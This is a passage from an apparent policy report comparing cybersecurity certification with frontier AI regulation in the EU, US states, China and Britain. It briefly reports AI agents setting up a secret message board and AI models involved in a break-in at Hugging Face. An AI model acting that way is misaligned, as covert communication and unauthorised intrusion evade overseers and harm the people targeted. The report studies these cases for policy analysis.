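Results still differ widely between agencies under the same law. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rates the EPA at level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics for fiscal 2025. For the same year, the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 26-10* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration met the baseline in only one of ten areas and had declined in three. ExecutiveGov reports that auditors made 19 recommendations to Veterans Affairs, many about problems they had raised before, and that the department did not concur.

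Sometimes agencies don't do what the list requires. In December 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to adopt secure settings for cloud software, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Few experts would dispute settings like these. In *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, Starks (2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline and that 78 were still not compliant the following February. The watchdog concluded that CISA lacks the power to make them comply.

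### FedRAMP 20x changes the evidence

The federal program FedRAMP assesses cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Under its older route, a provider writes a long description of how it meets each control, and an outside assessor checks it at one point in time. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a participant's field report, describes the pilot of a new route, FedRAMP 20x. The new route replaces the catalogue of controls with "key security indicators" and the written descriptions with automated, machine-readable evidence.

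FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) sets broad aims, such as using a cloud-native design to protect a service's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the provider shows how it meets them. For administrator logins, a provider used to describe its policy and attach screenshots, but now it might run a daily program that checks each administrator's account and reports how many require a second proof of identity. In the first pilot, FedRAMP still required an outside assessor to verify the evidence.

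This is an improvement because the evidence comes from the running system and a lapse can show up the next day. It doesn't help if the program never checks a forgotten server, which would create the same false reassurance as the encryption metric. Hourly reports on Alder's filter would show that it was running, but not that it worked.

Giving providers more freedom also makes their evidence harder to compare. In its review after the second pilot, FedRAMP praised the tailored approach for freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance", but also found that submissions were much quicker to assess when they had consistent file formats and clearly defined failure criteria. Some standardization will therefore probably return.

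The list is easier to revise than a statute. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) records several releases between October and December 2025, the last of which retired some indicators. According to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*, FedRAMP's new rules become mandatory in January 2027, and the program stops accepting applications under the old route in June 2027. It is too early to tell whether services approved under the new route suffer fewer breaches.

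### What a Common Criteria certificate attests

FISMA covers organizations. For products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards, governments use the Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s. The maker writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. A licensed laboratory, which the maker chooses and pays, evaluates the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate.

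The certificate usually carries an assurance level from 1 to 7. At level 1, the laboratory mostly tests whether the functions work. At level 4, it also examines the design and some of the source code, and level 7 requires formal mathematical methods. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, but the product may not resist more kinds of attack than one certified at a lower level.

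Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the requirements behind it assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users. Even if the certificate was entirely correct, a company could learn little from it about the danger from strangers on the internet. A certificate for Alder would have the same defect if it assumed nobody would try to get around Alder's filter.

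The laboratory evaluates one version of the product, with particular settings and often on particular hardware. If the customer switches on a feature that the evaluation excluded, the certificate doesn't cover the product in that configuration. Nor does it cover the new version that a patch creates. For a minor change, the maker can submit an analysis of its effects and ask the national body to extend the certificate, but a major change needs another evaluation.

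If a firewall maker issues a security patch every month and each evaluation takes six months, the newest certified version is always about six patches behind. A customer who insists on the certified version is left with security holes that attackers already know about. The EU's version of the scheme, in operation since February 2025, lets a laboratory evaluate the maker's patching process in advance, much as the FDA can approve a plan for changes to medical software.

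Even products certified at a high level can have serious flaws. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) disclosed a weakness in the encryption keys that certain chips generated. The chips had certificates above level 5, and the weakness affected roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards. However, *sec-certs* (Janovsky et al., 2024) analyzed thousands of certificates and found that some evaluation requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is encouraging, but manufacturers who submit to stricter requirements may also be better at writing secure software.

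### Payment cards and the Target breach

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard impose their own security standard, PCI DSS, on businesses that handle card payments. Large merchants undergo a yearly assessment, and merchants with systems exposed to the internet generally need quarterly scans by an approved company.

The American retailer Target said that it received its certification in September 2013. Within about three months, criminals had stolen the details of some 40 million payment cards. A Senate committee's staff concluded in 2014 that the company had missed several opportunities to stop the theft, including warnings from its own security software. The public record doesn't establish whether the certificate was wrong from the start, Target later fell out of compliance, or the standard required too little.

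The card industry has usually answered that no breached company turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because many companies are noncompliant at any given time and investigators look harder at those that have been breached. Verizon, whose investigators examine such breaches, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant when assessors returned within a year. If 30 percent of all merchants are compliant on a given day and compliance offers no protection, ten breached merchants in a row would all be noncompliant only about 3 percent of the time. A long run of such cases would therefore be evidence that the standard works if investigators examined other merchants just as closely. But after a breach they search until they find what went wrong, and some requirement usually covers it.

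Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the certifiers in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. They built an online shop into which they could insert 35 security flaws relevant to the standard, then submitted it to six scanning services. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers also ran a simple scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status.

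The merchant chooses the scanning service, pays for it and wants to pass, which gives a lenient service an advantage over a strict one. The experiment also suggests that a regulator could counter this by sending certifiers a product with known faults, without telling them, and withdrawing approval from those that pass it. For AI, the product could be a model with a deliberately weakened filter.

### Evidence that fixed baselines help

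Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, has a much shorter list of five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on access, and protection against malicious software. The basic certificate relies on a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds a hands-on technical test.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), by Such and colleagues, assessed whether the scheme's controls would stop attacks exploiting 200 randomly selected vulnerabilities on the networks of small and medium-sized businesses. The controls wholly or partly mitigated well over 90% of the vulnerabilities. This figure is closer to an upper limit on the scheme's effectiveness than a measurement of it, because the analysis assumed that companies applied the controls properly and that attackers used common, ready-made methods.

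The British government often cites insurance data showing that certified organizations make 92 percent fewer claims. But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would have had fewer claims anyway. Suppose that certification does nothing, that careful companies make a claim in 1 percent of years and that others do so in 5 percent. If every certified company is careful and only a fifth of the rest are, certified companies will make 76 percent fewer claims. For selection alone to produce a 92 percent gap, the less careful companies would have to claim about 15 times as often as the careful ones. That difference seems too large, so the controls probably prevent some claims, but the 92 percent figure doesn't measure how many.

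Requiring everyone to certify removes some of this selection. The wealth manager St. James's Place made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for its network of about 2,800 partner firms and reported an 80 percent fall in security incidents. There was no comparison group, and other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall.

American insurers' data fit the British results. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that hardened their systems, mainly by removing unnecessary features and access, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Requiring a second proof of identity made much less difference, and helped mainly where a company applied it to all its sensitive data and access. These are correlations among insured companies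 that described their own defenses, but they explain how a company can truthfully report a safeguard and get little benefit from it.

Baselines seem to work best against attackers who try the same methods on thousands of targets and move on when an attack fails. They offer less protection from someone who wants a particular target, such as the weights of a frontier model. Baselines also go out of date. Cyber Essentials gives organizations 14 days to install critical updates, which may be too long now that AI models can find and exploit flaws themselves.

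### Controls on paper and controls in use

Organizational researchers distinguish symbolic adoption, in which a company acquires a control mainly to look responsible, from substantive adoption, in which the control becomes part of daily work. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) examined more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more in hospitals that the statistical model classed as substantive adopters, and the benefit took time to appear.

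The researchers inferred symbolic adoption from features such as a hospital's size, age and ownership rather than observing it directly, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect breaches. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) provides some support of a different kind. Among 281 healthcare organizations, those that invested in security before a failure did better than those that waited for one, but the advantage was smaller when an outside requirement had forced the investment. A mandate can therefore raise the number of organizations with a control while lowering the average benefit of having it.

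### The fixed list or the enforcement?

When security fails, it matters whether the standard or its enforcement was at fault, because stricter inspections can't fix a standard that omits something important. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues (2020) examined American standards for tax data, payment cards and the electric grid to find what could still go wrong in an organization that followed each one perfectly. They found 148 problems of varying severity. Experts from organizations that use the standards reviewed 49 of them, confirmed 36 in their own organizations and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

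The exercise assumed full compliance, so those problems come from the lists. The study didn't measure how many of the problems had led to breaches. The researchers also found no clear procedure for reporting a flaw in a standard, although software companies have long had such procedures for their products.

The other failures divide as follows, though the sorting is a matter of judgment:

| Case | Fault in the list | Fault in enforcement |
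|---|---|---|
| Cloud settings at US agencies | No sign of one | Most agencies missed the deadline, and CISA could not compel them |
| Federal encryption metric | It counted systems instead of devices | None needed for the figure to mislead |
| Windows 2000 certificate | It assumed friendly users | None needed |
| Patched products under the Common Criteria | The certificate covers a fixed version | None needed |
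| Scans of online shops | Not the main problem | Approved services passed shops with flaws they should have caught |
| Target | Possible | Possible, including a lapse after certification |

Poor enforcement explains the widespread failures with well-understood controls, and a regulator can detect it with unannounced tests and penalize it. Faults in the list of controls are harder to find because every audit result may look good. Finding them requires attacking a fully compliant system, and the standard's owner must then change the list before attackers exploit the same gap.

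## Which approach do today's frontier AI laws take?

Lawmakers dealing with frontier AI have mostly started with risk management, whereas cybersecurity regulators began with fixed lists of controls and have spent two decades trying to adapt them to risk. In the EU and the US states that have acted, developers look for the dangers of their own models, choose safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI regimes differ most in what a government can do when it disagrees with a developer's decisions. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, California can fine a company for breaking rules the company set for itself, and Britain can only make requests.

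Governments once considered stricter rules than today's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls a period when OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models. CSIS now sees a consensus emerging that developers should be required to publish and follow safety frameworks, which is milder than licensing. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none is law.

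### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains both approaches. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, based on what people use a system for. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses Alder, a general-purpose model despite its strength in biology, to rank job applicants. The firm must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. "Appropriate" is too vague to assess against, so European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows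 it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A firm may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way.

The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the firm does this itself, and no outsider has to check the system before it goes on sale. The firm signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Notified bodies, the type of private certifier that failed to catch PIP's breast implants, assess some biometric systems and AI inside certain products that already need outside certification. Authorities can inspect any of these systems later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

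These rules come closer than the EU's others to certifying fixed properties, but they also require risk management. The firm must judge the residual risk acceptable, and the Act sets no limit on that risk. A harmonised standard could specify how to measure whether the firm's program ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Unless the standard also sets a maximum difference, the CE mark will show only that the firm measured the difference and was satisfied with it.

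The EU has postponed the rules mainly because the standards are late. Regulators who want to certify properties have to wait until there is an agreed list of them. The rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover will apply from August 2028.

None of this would certify Alder itself. The recruitment firm's program is high-risk because of what it is used for, but a frontier model has no single use, so the EU wrote separate rules for models.

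### How a developer accepts a risk under the EU Code

The EU AI Act sets basic documentation rules for all general-purpose models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. Developers of these higher-risk models must evaluate them (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

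These duties are too general to follow without guidance, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but unlike a harmonised standard, it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

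The safety and security chapter would take Alder's developer through these steps:

1. *Write a framework.* The developer sets out how it will assess risks, what it will accept and who is responsible.
2. *Identify the risks.* It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, and describe how each could lead to harm.
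3. *Analyze each risk.* It gathers outside evidence, tests Alder, models the paths to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may use numbers or words.
4. *Compare the result with the acceptance criteria.* These must include measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what the model can do, and at least one tier that Alder has not reached. The developer must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.
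5. *Decide.* The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.
6. *Report to the regulator.* The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally by the time it releases the model.

The safety margin matters for decisions like the one about Alder's filter. If the limit is 40 hours and outside experts needed 45, the developer has to explain why a five-hour margin is enough to allow for more skilled attackers. Under a purely voluntary framework, the developer could just record that Alder had passed.

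The Code also deals with some of the faults that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks. A developer can't choose to leave out cyberattacks, and it must define its tiers clearly enough to tell whether a model has reached them. It must usually bring in independent evaluators, though there are exceptions, such as when it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

But the Code does not set the level of acceptable risk. One developer could accept one additional attack per century and another could accept one per millennium, and both could comply if they justified their choices. On the grid of regulatory designs, the Code is still a macro-means rule, which requires a company to run a process.

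An inspector could check some parts of the Code with a checklist. For example, two auditors would nearly always agree on whether a developer had missed a deadline for reporting a serious incident. The developer must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach such as a theft of the weights, and within ten days after a death.

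### What the Commission can do now

The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require further safeguards. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

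This gives the EU a power that most other governments lack. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, the Commission has no official figure to compare with Alder's 40-hour limit, but it can run its own tests, conclude that the filter is too weak and order the developer to improve it. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the Commission can overrule that decision.

How often the Commission can do this will depend on its staff. The unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 people. Suppose ten developers each submit three reports a year, and a careful review of each report takes four people six weeks. Reviewing the reports would occupy about 16 people full time, nearly half the unit, before anyone had tested a model or investigated an incident. The developers have far more people who know the models well.

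Four months of enforcement is also too short a time to judge the results. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with a developer and let it respond before imposing a fine. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### China's refusal rates

China has the rule most like Alder's hypothetical certificate. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services there that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. The technical standard behind the assessment, first issued in 2024, sets pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer.

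The second figure is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. But the standard mainly covers what chatbots tell the public, including about politics, and companies compile their own test questions. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model couldn't help someone make a pathogen. Chinese regulators have shown that a government can use refusal rates as a standard in practice, but the refusals they chose to measure matter more for censorship than for catastrophic risk.

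### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they protect the model's weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies.

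The company must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), because companies hold most of the expertise, the law has them design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

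Critics complain that none of these laws requires safeguards to be adequate, and this is true of California's. A company's framework must describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law sets no standard for that review. Suppose Alder's developer publishes its 40-hour rule and then releases Alder after experts defeat the filter in 30 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty because the developer has broken its own framework. If the developer first lowers the threshold to 25 hours, it can release Alder lawfully, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

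New York's legislature tried to fill this gap in 2025 by passing a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and removed the prohibition. Legislators already had wording for a prohibition, so its omission was a political choice.

There are two good replies to the complaint. First, SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't claim that its filter works when its own tests show the opposite. Second, courts can examine a developer's conduct after something has gone wrong. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law through a hack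 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A published framework could help the plaintiffs in such a case by showing what the developer knew and promised. But lawsuits come too late for the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

*Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but that people may get hurt if they wait. It defends laws that make companies produce evidence because that evidence helps later lawmakers write better rules. This argument is persuasive as long as someone verifies the evidence. Singer and colleagues also say that SB 53 should not be the final step, and that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

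The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since fewer and vaguer commitments are harder to break. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this. California's penalties are also small. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is about 11 days of revenue. Bad press about a broken commitment would probably worry such a company more than California's fine.

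### The White House commitment

The US federal government has no frontier AI law, only a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

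The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

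The agreement originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting.

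These deadlines are in an odd order. Each company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own standards, so two companies could both receive a clean audit even if one's minimum standard is much weaker than the other's. The arrangement may still be useful, since an auditor with good access could find problems the company has missed. But so far it offers customers and the public less than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is at least based on the same published requirements for every company.

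### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23 and took its core from a much longer discussion draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that that draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's revised version has no such clause, and Obernolte has not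 formally joined it. It relies on independent verification organizations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to persuade the regulator before release, as with premarket approval for a pacemaker, whereas California's SB 53 leaves the state to discover violations afterward.

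The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the federal center for AI testing and standards, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

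SAFE could come closer to certification or to risk management, depending on standards that nobody has written. If the government required a model to resist a fixed set of attacks, SAFE would certify properties of the model. If it required a convincing argument that the risk was low, SAFE would be risk management with a stricter reviewer. A limit on capability growth would be harder to measure, because the regulator would need a score that rises steadily with a model's real ability and that a developer can't keep low by testing the model badly.

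Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is how long it would take to come into effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed SAFE in the spring of 2027, most of it would take effect in the autumn of 2028.

That assumes Congress passes a bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help. But a bill would still normally need the president's signature, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

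### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has no frontier AI law, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the best available tests of frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. The paper credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but says its access to models has been under threat.

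In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined gaps in AI regulation. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten. Even the most developed regimes elsewhere have many of the same gaps.

| Gap in Britain | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Names four risks; no limit on what is acceptable | Defines catastrophic risk; no limit on what is acceptable |
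| Legal power to get access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Usually, and the Commission can run its own tests | Companies disclose any outside evaluation |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly, through the Code | Companies describe how they manage risks from internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Report to the AI Office, normally by release | Public report by release |
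| Mandatory incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | No |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | Covered by the general risk assessment | No separate rule |
| Liability and redress | Left to other laws | Left mostly to other laws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. It is the one decision for which a mistaken estimate of residual risk can't be corrected, so it is surprising that neither regime has a stricter acceptance criterion for it.

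The committee also argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI's voluntary arrangements can't achieve that because they don't guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee recommends combining several measures, including targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

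A duty to prevent harm would regulate outcomes, which most of the laws above avoid doing. Like other duties about outcomes, it could weaken into a set of required processes once the government published guidance on how to comply. Britain would also have difficulty enforcing it abroad, and the committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models.

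The AI Security Institute (AISI) is working on the details that such guidance would need. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out AISI's plan to develop practices with companies and other governments, partly because risks now appear while developers are still building a model. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements, but that the results could later inform formal technical standards. Many certification schemes began with practices that careful companies had already adopted. The process is slow, though, and companies with the weakest practices have little reason to take part.

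*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the UK government intends to adjust existing legislation and improve its response to AI security incidents. By convention, the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so it should respond to the ten gaps by mid-January 2027.

### The regimes compared

This table is ordered roughly from certified properties to managed risk, with the voluntary arrangements last. The three US proposals could move if their wording changes. New York and Illinois broadly follow California.

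| Regime and status | Required property | Acceptance criterion | Assessor | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public generative AI services (in force) | Minimum and maximum refusal rates, among other requirements | The published pass marks | The company, then the regulator | No lawful public launch without filing |
| EU high-risk systems (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Data quality, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security, with details in harmonised standards | The company's judgment of residual risk | The company for most uses; a notified body for some | Withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
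| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal safety standards, possibly with limits on capability growth | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Blocked release; liability to third parties |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before release | The regulator's decision | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Not fixed in advance | Independent verification organizations | The government may block dangerous models |
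| EU models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity | The company's own, which the Commission can challenge | The company, usually with outside evaluators; then the AI Office | Orders to restrict or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Published framework, model reports and incident reports | The company's own | The company, with state oversight | Up to $1 million per violation |
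| White House commitment (voluntary) | Safety team, internal controls, auditor and board review | None stated | An auditor that the company hires | None |
| Britain (voluntary testing) | None specific to frontier models | None | AISI, with the company's consent | None |

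## How does each approach fail when a model is new in kind?

Lawmakers and developers have to plan for models that don't exist yet, and a new model can upset those plans in three ways. It may be much better at something testers already measure, such as breaking into computer networks. It may have an ability that nobody thought to test for. Or people may use it in a new way, for example by running thousands of copies that can leave one another messages, which can be dangerous even if the model has hardly changed.

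| What is new | Example | How certification fails | How risk management fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of a known ability | Alder's successor plans in an hour an experiment that took Alder weeks | The threshold or test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones | The developer expected slower progress and left too small a margin |
| A new ability | The successor can talk strangers into doing laboratory work for it | No requirement covers the ability, so the certificate stays valid | The hazard is not on the list, or nobody can estimate how often it will occur |
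| A new use | A customer connects Alder to an automated laboratory | The certificate covers only the setting in which the assessor tested the model | The developer carries forward its assessment of the old use |

Even a listed hazard is hard to assess if it has never happened. Before May 2026, a developer wondering how often its agents would set up a secret message board had no cases to count. One analyst could have defended a guess of once in 1,000 test runs and another a guess of once in a million, and the developer could not have calculated which was right.

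### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Certification and legal duties both need a rule for deciding which models to cover. The EU and California use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts and can't lower it by testing the model badly. But lawmakers are using it as a proxy for dangerous abilities, and it works only as long as the two rise together.

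The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

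When a model is near a compute threshold, the counting method can determine whether a law covers it. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on initial training, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating synthetic training data with an older model. The total under the EU's method is 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10²⁵ and that the law doesn't cover the model.

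Neither law counts the computing power a model uses after release. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Two customers could therefore get quite different abilities from the same model by paying for different amounts of computation.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that the 10²⁶-operation threshold already misses important models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. As backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that its figures include later stages of training. A commenter replying to that post guesses that the company's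 largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

If that guess is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company because of its largest models. But the duty to publish a report applies to each new frontier model, so the law would not require one for a Claude model below the compute threshold, however capable. The law would not cover a company whose models all fell below the threshold, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue. Such a company might use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one and takes far fewer operations. New York's legislature tried to close part of this gap with a 2025 bill that also covered some distilled models.

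IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June Anthropic has proposed a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10²⁶ alone meant that regulation didn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models were responsible for the break-in, and developers usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't easily check his claim. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other companies' figures either.

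Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two years of that progress. The lower threshold would also impose paperwork on developers of weaker models that pose little danger.

Other measures of training have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable.

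Despite these problems, thresholds can help decide which models deserve a closer look. The EU handles exceptions better than California. The Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model shouldn't be included. In California, a state agency will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting in January 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

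### When is a new model "similarly safe"?

A developer that updates its models every few weeks can't repeat a full risk assessment each time. The EU's Code of Practice lets it skip some of the work, including the usual outside evaluation, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so Alder's successor might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The developer has to meet three conditions:

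- It does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.
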